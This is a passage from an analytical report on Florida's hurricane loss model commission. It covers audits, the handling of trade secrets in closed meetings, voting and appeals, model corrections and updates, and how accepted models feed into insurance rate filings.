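The audit of the public model in May 2025 shows the disadvantage. Standard G-1 requires an organization to justify the age of its data. The auditors noted that the model used repair costs from 2008 and that the modelers had not validated its predictions for interiors and utilities against any damage observed after 2004. They marked the standard as verified. Their report mentions a discussion of the justification for the 2008 costs but does not give the justification.

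The old prices may be harmless if the model uses them only to express repairs as a share of a building's value, because general inflation affects both figures and cancels out. The share would still be wrong if roofing prices had risen much faster than prices for the rest of the house. The missing observations are a more serious concern, because Irma, Michael and Ian all damaged Florida homes after 2004. The team's structural engineer presumably had a view on whether the evidence was strong enough, and the commissioners would have benefited from reading it.

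The ban therefore weakens the audit on technical questions, most clearly in the case of Verisk's wind calculation. The specialists could not agree about it, so they passed the question to a commission whose meteorology and statistics seats were both vacant by the time it met in June. Leaving the decision to the commission is reasonable, but the auditors should be free to say how strong they find the evidence. The commission could still overrule them, but it would know what they thought.

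### What an audit costs

In 2023 the first on-site review took four days for six of the seven models (the public model and those of CoreLogic, Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company, Risk Management Solutions and Verisk) and three days for the Applied Research Associates model. Additional reviews took one day for Karen Clark & Company and two for Verisk, bringing the total to 30 days.

Verisk's 2025 audit took five auditors five days, or 25 auditor-days, not counting preparation or writing the report. Verisk's side spent up to 212 person-days in the review. That figure assumes everyone on its attendance lists was there throughout, but many specialists were probably needed only for their own subjects.

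The Verisk report doesn't list fees or expenses, so only the time is known. The state pays for the auditors' work and travel. The modeling organization has to prepare the submission, make staff available for the visit, and find qualified employees or outside experts to sign the certifications.

The review does not seem to require a large staff. Cotality brought seven people to its four-day review in April 2025, which amounts to at most 28 person-days, and the public model's team of 14 included several doctoral students. The commission accepted both models.

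## Protecting trade secrets during review

Auditors see a model's code, claims data and damage curves at the modeling organization, but the commissioners who vote on the model normally have to meet in public. According to the Commission's 2025 report, modeling organizations would not reveal trade secrets in public meetings because competitors sat in the audience or could get the transcript. They were willing to reveal all their trade secrets if the information stayed confidential and within their control.

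The commission's rules now let reviewers look at nearly everything in a model, while the modeling organization keeps almost all of the documents.

### How the law changed

Florida's constitution gives the public a right to inspect government records and attend government meetings, and the 1995 law that created the commission made no exception for trade secrets. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019), the commission worked around this by reviewing each model's trade secrets separately. It questioned the company about the rest of the model in open meetings. The Professional Team, a group of contractors, examined the trade secrets on site and reported its findings in an open hearing, so commissioners had to vote on parts of a model that they had not seen.

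Four laws have changed this since 2005.

| Year | What the legislature did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | exempted hurricane modelers' trade secrets from the public-records law and allowed closed meetings to discuss them | October 2, 2010 |
| 2010 | changed the definition of a trade secret and required a recording of every closed meeting | October 2, 2015 |
| 2014 | extended both exemptions to flood models | October 2, 2019 |
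| 2019 | removed the expiry date | none |

The 2005 exemption covers trade secrets used in designing and constructing a model when a private company provides them to the commission, the Office of Insurance Regulation or the state's consumer advocate. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to public records and public meetings* (2005) justified the exemption on the grounds that companies had invested heavily in their models and disclosure would give competitors an unfair advantage. Another reason was that protection would give the three offices access to "all aspects" of the models and encourage companies to submit them. Meetings where the secrets were discussed also had to be private, because competitors could otherwise learn them by attending.

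The argument that an exemption would encourage submissions was the weakest, since six private companies had already won acceptance for their models without one. Commissioners, at least, did gain more access. After the commission accepted AIR's 2006 model, the company said that commissioners now had unprecedented access to model assumptions, including trade secrets, according to World Insurance Report's *Florida certifies hurricane risk models*. AIR had an interest in presenting its model as thoroughly checked, but its statement fits the change in the law.

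The original definition of a trade secret came from a criminal statute on theft. In 2010 the legislature replaced it with the Uniform Trade Secrets Act definition, to match other Florida exemptions. That definition requires that the information have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and that its owner make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

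The 2010 bill met little opposition, passing the Senate 37–1 and the House 113–0, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 7119*. The constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to create or expand an exemption, so the 2005 and 2014 laws must also have had wide support. For flood models, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to public records and meetings* (2014) largely repeated the reasons given in 2005.

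The expiry dates came from Florida's Open Government Sunset Review Act, under which a new or substantially expanded exemption lapses after about five years unless the legislature renews it. For the last review, Senate staff asked the commission the Act's questions. The commission replied in September 2018 that disclosure would hurt the companies' business, that nobody could readily obtain the secrets by other means, and that no other exemption protected them. The commission was not neutral, because it depends on the companies' cooperation. Since 2019, the legislature has had no deadline for reviewing the exemption again.

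The Florida Senate staff also argued that publishing everything inside a model would let others replicate it and destroy its entire value. The loss would probably not be total, because insurers also pay for software, updates and support, but a competitor could save years of research.

### What the public can see

A modeling organization must answer every disclosure in its public submission. To support its claim that it meets a standard, it may describe secret material in general terms, and the auditors will see the material itself. It may withhold four forms if it considers them trade secrets, but it must publish related information on other forms.

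| Form | What the organization may withhold | Related public information |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | modeled losses against Citizens' claims | Form S-4, the same comparison for insurers' claims |
| V-3 | damage and loss costs for houses with and without protective features | Form V-2, the percentage change in damage from each feature |
| V-5 | changes in Form V-3 since the last accepted model | Form V-4, changes in Form V-2 |
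| A-6 | loss costs for imaginary houses that differ in deductible, age, strength and height | Forms A-1 and A-4, loss costs by ZIP Code and county |

The commission posts the final submission for each accepted model on its website. Anyone who wants the original version must file a public-records request. Comparing the two would show what the modeling organization changed during the review, but not the secret evidence behind the changes.

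Everything a modeling organization gives the commission in writing is a public record, except closed-meeting documents. The organization therefore shows its trade secrets to the auditors but does not give them copies to take away.

### How reviewers handle secrets

The modeling organization is responsible for telling reviewers what is secret. Auditors, staff and visiting commissioners may take notes only in a workbook from the commission's staff or on the organization's own materials. The organization then goes through the workbooks and removes any page it believes contains a secret. Staff seal the removed pages in an envelope and bring them to the closed meeting.

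At the end of the visit, everyone must attest that they have deleted secret files and digital notes from their computers and emptied the recycle bin. After a remote review, they must also ship printed material back by overnight delivery within one business day and confirm in writing that they kept no copies.

The organization also has the right to remove trade secrets from the draft audit report. If the auditors dispute that a passage is secret, it still stays out of the public version, but staff seal it in an envelope and the team leader signs across the seal. Staff store the envelope securely, then open it at the closed meeting and distribute the passage. They reseal it afterward and destroy it once the state's records retention schedule allows. The published report must show where the organization removed material.

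This rule stops a company from hiding an unfavorable finding from the commissioners by calling it a trade secret, but the company can still hide it from the public. No one in the procedure decides whether the passage meets the legal definition of a trade secret, so in practice the company's claim stands. An outsider would presumably have to go to court to challenge it.

#### The closed meeting

The commission holds the closed meeting before it publicly discusses and votes on a model. Only commissioners, their staff, the Professional Team and people chosen by the modeling organization may attend. Attendees have no access to their phones, laptops or briefcases, except for equipment needed for the presentation or for members taking part remotely.

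The modeling company hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room, along with any notes others have taken. If the trade secret material differs significantly from what the auditors reviewed, the commission must suspend the review until the auditors have examined it. This prevents the company from showing the auditors and the commissioners different evidence.

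In the closed meeting, commissioners may discuss only trade secrets and any public information they need to understand them, and they must discuss that public information again in the public session. They may not vote on the model in the closed meeting. The closed meeting does not need a quorum, so a commissioner could in principle miss it and still vote on the model.

No court reporter makes a transcript, but staff must record the whole meeting. The public has no right to hear the recording. The statute makes the trade secrets "confidential and exempt" but the recordings only "exempt". Under Florida law, officials may choose to release records that are only exempt in some circumstances, but they may release confidential ones only where the legislature or a court allows it. The secrets on a recording would presumably stay confidential even if officials released the rest.

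Two limits apply to what commissioners learn. The organization must leave out anything that its contracts with third parties prevent it from disclosing, which could include some insurers' claims. Commissioners must put their questions about secrets to the organization, not to the auditors. The auditors' role is to confirm that the information matches what they saw on site, and they may not discuss an organization's secrets with commissioners outside the closed meeting.

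A commissioner can ask to attend the on-site review. The commission must approve the request, and the State Board of Administration must authorize the travel. The commissioner watches the auditors work and can question the modelers in separate meetings. The open-meeting law prohibits commissioners from discussing the model with each other there.

### Penalties for disclosure

A person who discloses or uses a trade secret without consent can owe its owner damages if they knew or had reason to know that they had a duty to protect it. The damages can cover the owner's actual loss and any unjust gain not already counted in that loss.

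Criminal penalties may apply if the information also meets the definition in the theft statute. Willfully taking or using a trade secret without authorization, to deprive the owner of it or to exploit it, is a third-degree felony, and trafficking in one is a second-degree felony. An auditor who carelessly described a company's damage curve at a conference could therefore face a lawsuit but probably not prosecution.

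These laws matter most for what reviewers remember, because auditors still know a company's methods after deleting its files, and the same team reviews competing models. The auditors' contracts contain a confidentiality clause. The commission's rules also forbid auditors to use a trade secret against its owner's interests or to discuss other models during a review.

Commissioners' immunity from lawsuits probably would not cover a leak, because it applies only to actions they take in performing their duties. The statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *An act relating to public records and public meetings* (2005), gives State Board employees the same immunity. It does not mention contracted auditors, although the commission may waive in writing negligence claims against its consultants.

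### Following Form V-3 from the audit to the vote

Form V-3 covers features that protect a house from wind, such as shutters, roof straps and stronger garage doors. The organization uses two hypothetical houses, one wood-frame and one masonry, both built in 1995 and located in the same ZIP Code in Lee County on the southwest coast. It calculates the average damage to each house at five wind speeds from 60 to 160 miles per hour, then repeats the calculation with each of more than 20 features added. It also reports the loss costs.

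The public Form V-2 covers the same houses but gives only the percentage by which each feature changes damage. In this invented example, two models produce the same published percentage for shutters on the wood-frame house at 110 miles per hour.

| Model | Damage without shutters (secret) | Damage with shutters (secret) | Reduction (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of the building's value | 8% | 20% |
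| B | 30% of the building's value | 24% | 20% |

If the building is worth $300,000, shutters prevent $6,000 of damage in model A and $18,000 in model B. Another public form, V-1, helps a little. It reports damage at each wind speed for four building types combined, and damage to each type for all wind speeds combined, so readers can't tell from it how much damage a wood-frame house suffers at 110 miles per hour.

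Suppose the builders of model B withhold Form V-3 when they submit the model for review. They file Form V-2 publicly, and at least two business days before the on-site review, they give the auditors electronic access to Form V-3 for both the new model and the accepted one.

The auditors review the form under standard V-4, which covers protective features. They also check the claims data, engineering analysis or expert judgment behind the figures, and how the model combines several features on one house. They then delete their copies of the files.

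In the closed meeting, the builders hand out printed copies of the form. They must explain whether each feature has a logical effect, how a house with four improvements compares with houses that have only one, why they left out any feature, and what has changed since the accepted model. Suppose a commissioner knows of surveys that found about 10 percent damage to such houses at this wind speed. The commissioner can ask why model B predicts 30 percent. Form V-2 alone would not have given the commissioner enough information to ask this. The builders answer and then collect the copies.

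In the public meeting, the builders explain how the model meets standard V-4, using evidence such as Form V-2. The rules do not let them simply assert that it does. The commissioners then vote by roll call. A commissioner who still finds 30 percent too high can vote no, but cannot cite the figure in public without revealing the secret. The public transcript might therefore never include the reason for a commissioner's vote.

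### The public model as an open alternative

The Office of Insurance Regulation funded Florida International University to develop the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The exemption for modelers' trade secrets covers only secrets that a private company provides, so as worded it does not apply to a state university's model. An organization that does not use the closed meeting must present the same material in public, and one that does not consider the four forms secret must include them in its submission.

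Researchers who work on the model also publish in journals. Oxenyuk and colleagues, for example, published their search for better-fitting storm distributions, so other statisticians can examine the alternatives they tried. Commercial modelers must publish the distributions they chose but don't have to publish the ones they rejected.

The public model is less open than its name suggests, because much of its evidence comes from insurers. The 2005 law also exempted insurers' loss data from public disclosure when sent to the regulator or to a state university center for the public model. The Florida Senate version of the bill defined this data to include each insured property's type, age, location and wind protection, its coverage, and the damage the insurer paid for. The legislature reasoned that a competitor could use such details to win customers with lower prices. The university publishes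 only totals for each storm, so outsiders don't have the individual records they would need to refit the damage curves.

The commission does not appear to treat the model differently because it is open. The model's on-site review in 2023 was as long as most others, and its 2025 submission had more deficiencies than any competitor's.

The model's openness did not keep its evidence current either. Outside scientists could have raised the auditors' concerns about its old repair costs and damage observations, but few may have had a reason to study the model as closely as professional auditors, whose job required it.

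### Whether the secrecy is justified

Outside scientists can use the public forms to compare the models' loss costs for every ZIP Code in Florida, but they cannot rerun a commercial model or find out which assumption makes its estimate higher than another's. Homeowners have even less information. The consumer advocate may see the trade secrets on their behalf but cannot tell them how a secret damage curve affects their premiums.

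Publication would not replace the audit, though, because an audit is better at finding differences between a company's description of its model and what the software does. Journal referees rarely read all of a model's code or spend four days questioning the people who wrote it. Outsiders also could not use a published description of the method to trace a change into the source code, as the auditors did at Verisk. But publication is better at exposing questionable assumptions, because it attracts scientists who disagree with the modelers and have no contract with the state.

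On balance, the exemptions have improved the review. Before 2005, neither the public nor most commissioners could see the secret parts of a model. Closing some meetings let the commissioners see them, and the public lost little access.

The rules are stricter than protecting trade secrets requires. Commissioners who did not attend the on-site review first see Form V-3 when the closed meeting starts, and they must return it at the end. They depend on the company to interpret it, because the auditors are only allowed to confirm that it matches what they saw. Letting the auditors assess the evidence in that meeting would reveal nothing new to a competitor, because everyone there is already allowed to know the secrets.

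The commission could also explain its reasons more fully to the public. After the closed meeting on Verisk's model, for example, it could have described the kind of evidence commissioners saw on the disputed wind calculation and why that evidence satisfied them, without publishing equations or data.

The commission could go further by requiring companies to release Form V-3 several years after a model's acceptance expires. Outsiders could then compare old damage estimates with claims from later hurricanes. Companies would object that they reuse damage curves from one version to the next, and publishing the form after a short delay could indeed help competitors. A ten-year delay would span five revisions of the standards, and by then the form would probably be more useful to researchers than to competitors.

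## Voting on a model and handling later changes

After the audit, the commissioners vote in public on whether a model meets the standards. The model needs a majority on every standard, so one with excellent meteorology still fails if the commissioners find its treatment of deductibles faulty.

### The meeting and the vote

The commission's agenda for June 2025 gave each commercial model four and a quarter hours. This included a 20-minute overview by the company, a two-hour closed meeting on trade secret items, and 90 minutes for the public discussion and vote, with breaks in between. For the public model, the two hours on the trade secret items were part of the open session.

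Under the rules in the 2025 report, an organization with an accepted model must also explain what it has changed and how the changes affect loss costs and probable maximum losses. An organization whose model the commission has never accepted gives a longer overview that lasts about an hour.

In the public session, the chair reads the title of each standard. The modeling organization explains how its model complies, the Professional Team comments, and commissioners ask questions. At the end of each of the six groups of standards, any commissioner may ask for a separate vote on a particular standard. The commission then votes by roll call on the group's remaining standards together, so a model can pass in as few as six roll-call votes. With 38 standards, a 90-minute session leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, so commissioners have to do most of their thinking beforehand, from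 the submission, the audit report and the closed meeting.

A model needs votes from a majority of the members present, so a tie defeats it. Version 8.0.1a of the model from RMS, now part of Moody's, failed this way on June 3, 2009. The eight commissioners present split 4–4 over a meteorological detail that affected two standards, according to the law firm Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology June 2-3 Meeting Report* (2009).

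In 1996 the commission could accept a model subject to modification, but it no longer does so. If commissioners find at the meeting that material is missing, they set a deadline for the correction and delay the vote on the affected standards until at least one auditor has checked it.

### The acceptance letter

The chair sends a successful organization a letter confirming that the model complies with the standards and is "sufficiently accurate and reliable" for projecting loss costs and probable maximum losses for residential property in Florida. The commission fixes the wording in advance, and the Office of Insurance Regulation receives a copy.

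The word "sufficiently" ties the finding to the purpose of setting home insurance rates, but the letter gives no margin of error. A reader who does not know how the commission defines accuracy could easily read the letter as a claim about how close the estimates are to real losses.

### Appeals

A modeling organization that loses the vote has 30 days to appeal in writing. It must identify the disputed standards, give its reasons and provide supporting data. The commission then has 60 days to hold a public meeting on the appeal, where it decides by majority whether to reconsider the model. If the commission wants more information, it has ten days to send questions, and the organization has ten days to answer.

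The commission votes separately on each standard it reconsiders. It can reopen standards that the model had already passed if new information casts doubt on them, so an appeal carries some risk. If the model fails again, the decision is final, and the organization must wait for the next revision of the standards.

RMS asked for reconsideration a week after its tied vote. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Certifies RMS Model 8.0.1a* (2009) reports that on July 24, 2009 the commission agreed to reconsider the model and unanimously approved it on both standards. The version number had not changed, so RMS apparently persuaded the doubtful members by explaining the model better, not by changing it. The commission's list of meetings since 2000 shows only one other outright refusal, when the commission refused the public model on June 16, 2011 before accepting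 it that August. The list doesn't include a reason for either decision.

### When the model in use differs from the accepted one

The acceptance letter names the version of the model and the software platforms that run it. It also limits acceptance to the settings the organization has declared suitable for Florida rate filings. If the organization discovers that its clients are using anything that differs from the accepted model, it must notify the commission without delay and explain the cause, the effect on losses and its plans to prevent a repeat. It must also run both versions and submit five forms comparing their results, using unrounded figures in the calculations. The chair and at least three auditors check the comparison.

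The size of the difference determines what happens next.

| Type | Loss costs by ZIP Code | Probable maximum losses | Effect on acceptance | Time to correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | no change | no change | none, if the organization documents the difference | no correction required |
| II | some change, but no more than 1 percent anywhere | some change, but none in the third significant digit after rounding | suspension only if the organization misses the deadline | 14 days |
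| III | more than 1 percent in at least one ZIP Code, or the change in the next column | a change in the third significant digit or higher | immediate suspension | 60 days |

Both deadlines start when the organization notifies the commission. If auditors or commissioners discover a Type III difference during a review, the 60 days start at the discovery. An organization that misses the 60-day deadline loses its acceptance, though it can appeal. For Type II and III differences, the commission must vote on the corrected model, which gets a new version number but keeps the old expiry date.

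Suppose a model gives one ZIP Code a loss cost of $5.00, and the company finds an error. If the correct figure is $5.04, the difference is 0.8 percent and counts as Type II. If it is $5.06, the difference is 1.2 percent and counts as Type III, and the commission suspends the model for the whole state. On a house insured for $300,000, the expected yearly loss would rise from $1,500 to $1,512 in the first case and $1,518 in the second.

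The test for probable maximum losses is whether a correction changes the loss when rounded to three significant digits. If the 1-in-100 loss is $54.32 billion, a correction to $54.34 billion is Type II because both figures round to $54.3 billion, but a correction to $54.36 billion is Type III because it rounds to $54.4 billion, even though the change is less than 0.1 percent.

This makes the second test erratic. An increase from $54.26 billion to $54.34 billion is Type II, but an increase a quarter as large, from $54.34 billion to $54.36 billion, is Type III. A percentage limit would be fairer, and the commission already has one for comparing software platforms.

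All three types concern differences from the accepted model. If a hurricane revealed that an accepted model underestimated damage by half, none of these rules would apply, because the model would still be the one the commission had accepted. The organization could correct its damage curves in its next submission, but the three categories would not require it to do so sooner.

### Updates between reviews

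Software companies release new versions far more often than every two years. The commission therefore allows several kinds of update without a full review:

- **Model updates that leave Florida results unchanged.** A company might revise its model for another state and give the whole product a new version number. The chair reviews the change with at least three auditors.
- **Platform updates.** The hurricane model stays the same, but the software that runs it changes. The chair needs the advice of only two auditors, and insurers may use the new platform for up to 60 days while they wait for the chair's letter.
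- **New ZIP Code data.** Loss costs may change, but the organization must show that the changes follow logically from the new boundaries and population centers. It must list every center that has moved a mile or more.
- **Changes to match a flood model.** An organization with both kinds of model may update one to keep it consistent with the other. The chair can approve minor effects on losses, but significant ones go to the full commission.

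An organization can also submit several platforms together at the start of a review. The commission treats them as equivalent if their loss costs agree to the third decimal place, which is a tenth of a cent, and their probable maximum losses differ by no more than 0.5 percent.

Platform updates are routine. Verisk asked for one on June 13, 2025, the day after the commission accepted its model, and received the commission's approval letter (2025) six days later. Twelve of Moody's thirteen entries on the commission's list of accepted models are approvals of platform updates. The first of these, which Martin signed on June 26, 2025, also took six days.

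Because the commission could not send a team of auditors to check each of these, it relies mainly on a certification form signed by a senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist at the modeling organization. The signers certify that they have run the main output forms and found no change, but they must submit those forms only if the chair asks. In a letter to RMS about an earlier update, the commission's chair agreed only that the new platform "appears functionally equivalent" to the old one.

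This trust carries a risk, because a software update can introduce an error into a sound model. In January 2015 AIR, now Verisk, reported a mistake in how version 1.5.3 of its Touchstone platform applied deductibles. The commission's auditors compared the deductible steps in versions 1.5.2 and 1.5.3, then checked the corrected code and its revision history (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2015). The comparison suggests that the update introduced the error. Requiring the output forms with every platform update would be a safeguard that adds little work, since the signatories must already have produced them. It would catch only errors that affect those forms, though, and some of the forms assume no deductible.

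The current procedure grew out of a case in 2011. An insurer had filed rates using an interim version of AIR's software that the commission had not accepted, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Report*. That September the commission accepted the combination for 60 days. In November it delegated AIR's request about different software versions to the chair, with advice from the Professional Team.

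### Expiry

Every acceptance expires on a fixed date, even if the chair has since approved updates to the model. Insurers may continue to use the model in rate filings for 120 days after that date.

The grace period matters when a review runs late. The commission accepted six models under the 2021 standards in June and July 2023 but did not accept Verisk's until January 4, 2024, after a second audit. If the previous acceptances ended in November 2023, as the usual schedule implies, Verisk's model went about two months without a current acceptance.

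A similar delay is possible in the current cycle. Moody's asked to move the submission deadline from November 1, 2026 to January 15, 2027. The request was on the commission's agenda for January 6, 2026, but it is unclear whether the commission agreed.

### Rejections, withdrawals and corrections since 2000

The table combines the list of meetings in the 2025 report with the Colodny Fass reports, news coverage and the 2015 audit report. Where the table shows no cause, the list of meetings gives only the decision.

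| Date | Model | What happened | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | AIR | commission postponed its decision | not given | accepted July 28, 2000 |
| May 2000 | Risk Engineering | commission suspended consideration | not given | never accepted |
| May 2007 | RMS 6.0 | company withdrew it before the vote | five-year storm rates | long-term version accepted June 21, 2007 |
| June 3, 2009 | RMS 8.0.1a | tied vote, not accepted | meteorological detail | accepted July 24, 2009 |
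| October 26, 2010 | AIR 12.0 | acceptance suspended | error in the software implementation | corrected version accepted November 8, 2010 |
| June 16, 2011 | Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model | not accepted | not given | accepted August 2011 |
| September 2011 | RMS 11.0, service pack 1 | acceptance withdrawn | not given | corrected service pack 2 accepted at the same meeting |
| March 7, 2013 | RMS | acceptance rescinded | error reported by RMS, not described | corrected version accepted the same day |
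| February 19, 2015 | Applied Research Associates | acceptance suspended | error reported by the company, not described | corrected version accepted April 22, 2015 |
| February 19, 2015 | AIR | commission discussed the error, no suspension listed | deductibles in Touchstone 1.5.3 | auditors checked the correction, next model accepted June 3, 2015 |
| December 13, 2016 | Applied Research Associates | corrected version accepted | not given | same |
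| February 3, 2022 | Applied Research Associates | corrected version accepted | not given | same |

The record before 2000 is harder to interpret. Four companies presented models in April 1996, and the Commission accepted only AIR's under the first standards, but the list shows no votes against the other three.

The 2010 suspension is the best documented. The commission had accepted AIR's model on June 8, so insurers could have used the faulty version for more than four months. The commission suspended the model at an emergency meeting, and a few auditors then visited the company to check the corrections. The commission unanimously approved the new version 13 days after the suspension, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Revised AIR Model* (2010).

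The 2007 case is the clearest dispute over science. RMS withdrew its model before any vote, although PropertyCasualty360 (2007) described it as rejected. Howard Eagelfeld, a commissioner, told Claims Journal (2007) that the auditors could not verify that RMS's expert elicitation was an acceptable technique. They questioned how RMS chose its meteorologists, some of the questions it asked them, and its use of years with warm sea surfaces.

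The commission then accepted a version of RMS's model based on the historical average, so insurers could use that version in Florida rate filings. Colodny Fass' *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* reported that RMS still recommended its higher medium-term rates to insurers for managing their own risk.

### Why Applied Research Associates has no current acceptance

The commission last accepted a model from Applied Research Associates, HurLoss 11.0, on June 2, 2023, and that acceptance later expired. It did not reject the company's model under the 2023 standards. The agenda for the June 2025 votes lists no model from the company, and Intelligent Insurer reported that every organization seeking approval received it.

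Submissions were due by November 1, 2024. The company most likely did not submit a model, though it could have withdrawn one early in the review. Neither the company nor the commission appears to have given a reason. Past rejections are an unlikely explanation, since Applied Research Associates' *ARA Announces Approval of Hurricane Model by Florida Using Climate Conditioning* described the model as accepted every time the company had submitted it since 2000. The company had to correct accepted versions three times, in 2015, 2016 and 2022, more often than any competitor on the list. These corrections may have made the review less attractive, but there is no direct evidence of this.

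The 2025 rules treat any organization without an acceptance under the 2023 standards as new. To return, a company that passed under 17 earlier sets of standards would have to complete Form S-6 again and reintroduce every component of its model to the auditors.

### Whether so few rejections mean leniency

The commission's list records 91 acceptances under the 1999 through 2023 standards. In 89 of these cases the model never failed a vote, and in the other two it failed a vote but passed on reconsideration. Of the builders whose models reached a commission meeting in those years, only Risk Engineering never had one accepted.

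Much of the selection happens before the vote, which makes the high pass rate less alarming. Companies know the standards a year in advance, and most have been through the review many times. They also hear the auditors' objections before the commission meets, so a company that expects to fail can fix its model or withdraw it.

There is plenty of evidence that reviews lead to corrections. In April 2010 the commission gave AIR one week to address nine deficiencies and issues (Colodny Fass, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Advances Review of AIR Worldwide*, 2010). In December 2014 it asked every modeler under review for corrections (Colodny Fass, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Asks Modelers to Address Deficiencies*, 2014). But a deficiency is usually a gap in the paperwork, so these corrections are weak evidence that the commission is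 demanding on the science. The 2007 withdrawal is better evidence, because RMS had to give up a central assumption. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, complained at the time that RMS had found the environment in Florida "hostile".

Since 2010, organizations have reported or corrected errors in accepted models at least seven times, affecting six of the 46 models accepted under the 2009 to 2023 standards. The audits probably missed some of these errors, although others may have entered the software afterward. There were probably more errors than these, because the commission depends largely on companies to report their own mistakes. A company that reports a Type III difference faces immediate suspension, and the rules on later differences set no penalty for reporting late. The main deterrent is the next audit, in which the auditors compare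 the new model with the old one and ask about unexpected changes.

The pass rate is therefore high mostly because modelers fix problems before the vote, but the commission may still be lenient. It is strict about documents, versions and arithmetic, but has rarely rejected a model on scientific grounds. The only rejection with a published scientific cause, a tie vote in 2009, lasted 51 days before the commission accepted the same model. The commission's records would be more informative if it published the cause of every correction and the standards that each model failed at its first audit.

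## Using an accepted model to set insurance rates

An insurer uses an accepted model to estimate the hurricane losses in its rate filing, and the Office of Insurance Regulation then decides whether the entire rate is lawful.

### The legal force of acceptance

Under section 627.0628(3) of the Florida Statutes, an insurer must estimate hurricane losses and probable maximum losses for a filing using methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable. The insurer may not modify or adjust those methods or models.

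If an insurer's claims from Hurricane Ian were 20 percent above its model's estimate, the insurer could not raise the model's loss costs by 20 percent. It could switch to another accepted model or wait for the modeling organization to submit a new version. This ban keeps insurers from tampering with results after the audit, but it also rules out corrections that their own claims might justify.

The 120-day grace period let insurers use models accepted under the 2021 standards in rate filings until March 1, 2026. The deadline applies to filings, so rates the office had already approved presumably stayed in force.

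Acceptance has not always mattered this much in rate setting. The table is based on versions of the statute from several years and on legislative staff reports, including the Florida Senate's *Review of Alternatives to Property and Casualty Insurance Rate Regulation in Florida* (2000).

| Year of change | Effect of acceptance on a rate filing |
|---|---|
| 1995 | the commission's findings bind the regulator, with some exceptions |
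| 1996 | the findings are only "admissible and relevant" evidence |
| 2005 | the findings count as evidence only if the regulator and the consumer advocate can see all of a model's assumptions and disclose them in a rate proceeding |
| 2008 | insurers must use accepted models and may not adjust them, and the 2005 condition disappears |
| 2023 | insurers may average two or more accepted models |

In the 2006 Florida Statutes, the legislature stated its intent that insurers "may" use the commission's standards and guidelines in rate filings. The statute now uses "must", a change made by Senate Bill 2860, which took effect on July 1, 2008.

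The 2005 condition addressed a complaint that the Florida Senate staff had recorded five years earlier. Critics argued that regulators could not judge a model's reliability without knowing its assumptions, and that accepted models differed widely. Insurers replied that regulators could see the confidential details if they agreed not to reveal them, and that investors relied on the models to decide whether to invest in Florida insurance. The regulator criticized insurers for relying on models to set prices, but required them to use models to show that they had enough capital and reinsurance to take over policies from the state's insurers of last resort.

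After the 2008 law, insurers could no longer file with a method the commission had not accepted, and the office could no longer exclude an accepted model because some of its assumptions were hidden. The office kept some access to those assumptions. One of its actuaries has a seat on the commission, and the statute allows officials to close part of a rate proceeding to discuss a model's trade secrets.

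The Catastrophe Fund has more freedom than insurers because it is required to use accepted methods only as far as feasible, and the ban on adjustments applies only to insurers.

### What the Office of Insurance Regulation decides

The office may reject a rate that is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. According to the Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025), a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit for the risk involved, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the services provided. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, even with investment income. It is unfairly discriminatory if price differences do not reasonably match differences in expected losses and expenses.

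Projected hurricane losses are one of 15 factors the office must consider. Others include past losses, expenses, competition, investment income, reinsurance costs and "the reasonableness of the judgment reflected in the filing".

An insurer can file at least 90 days before it wants a new rate to take effect. If the office does not announce a decision within those 90 days, the law treats the rate as approved. An insurer can also start charging the new rate and file within 30 days afterward, but the office may then order refunds. A senior executive and the chief actuary must swear under penalty of perjury that, to their knowledge, the filing contains no untrue or misleading statement of material fact.

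If the office challenges a rate, the insurer normally has to prove that the rate is lawful. For homes that would cost $1 million or more to rebuild, the office has to prove that the rate is excessive.

#### How the office can question a model's use

The statute requires insurers to use the commission's standards and guidelines unless evidence shows that the insurer applied them erroneously. The office can therefore challenge how an insurer used a model without challenging the model itself. For instance, if an insurer entered 1980s houses as new construction, the model would produce the wrong losses even if it worked correctly. The office can require the insurer to supply, at the insurer's expense, all the information needed to evaluate the filing.

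The office can also compare a filing with the results of the state's public model. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* gives insurers access to that model's assumptions and detailed results, so they can make the same comparison before they file.

The office has strong powers to obtain an insurer's documents. In January 2008 it barred Allstate's Florida companies from writing new policies because they had not produced subpoenaed documents. According to Florida Senate staff, the First District Court of Appeal upheld the order on April 4 and ruled that the office could issue it without first asking a circuit court to enforce the subpoenas. The ruling did not concern hurricane models, and an insurer that licenses a model might not have the model's secret code.

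#### Disputes over rate increases

Between 1996 and 2007, an insurer could take a rejected filing to three arbitrators, one chosen by the insurer, one by the regulator and a third by the first two. Eleven insurers had done so by March 2005, and the regulator had won only one of the cases. The legislature suspended arbitration in 2007, and current law provides for a hearing before an administrative law judge instead.

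The office did much better in hearings. The table shows three 2008 cases, taken from Insurance Journal (2008), the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Florida Insurance Commissioner Issues Final Order in Florida Farm Bureau Rate Challenge* (2008), and Colodny Fass' *OIR Issues Final Order Denying State Farm Rate Increase*.

| Insurer | Average increase requested | Hearing | Judge's recommendation |
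|---|---|---|---|
| Farm Bureau | 30.3 percent | January 14–17 | reject |
| Hartford | 39.6 percent | January 22–24 | reject |
| State Farm Florida | 47.1 percent | October 27–30 | reject |

The Hartford and Farm Bureau cases followed a 2007 law that expanded the Catastrophe Fund's coverage by $12 billion. The state expected insurers to buy this cheaper reinsurance and pass on the savings. Both companies first cut their rates and then asked for large increases.

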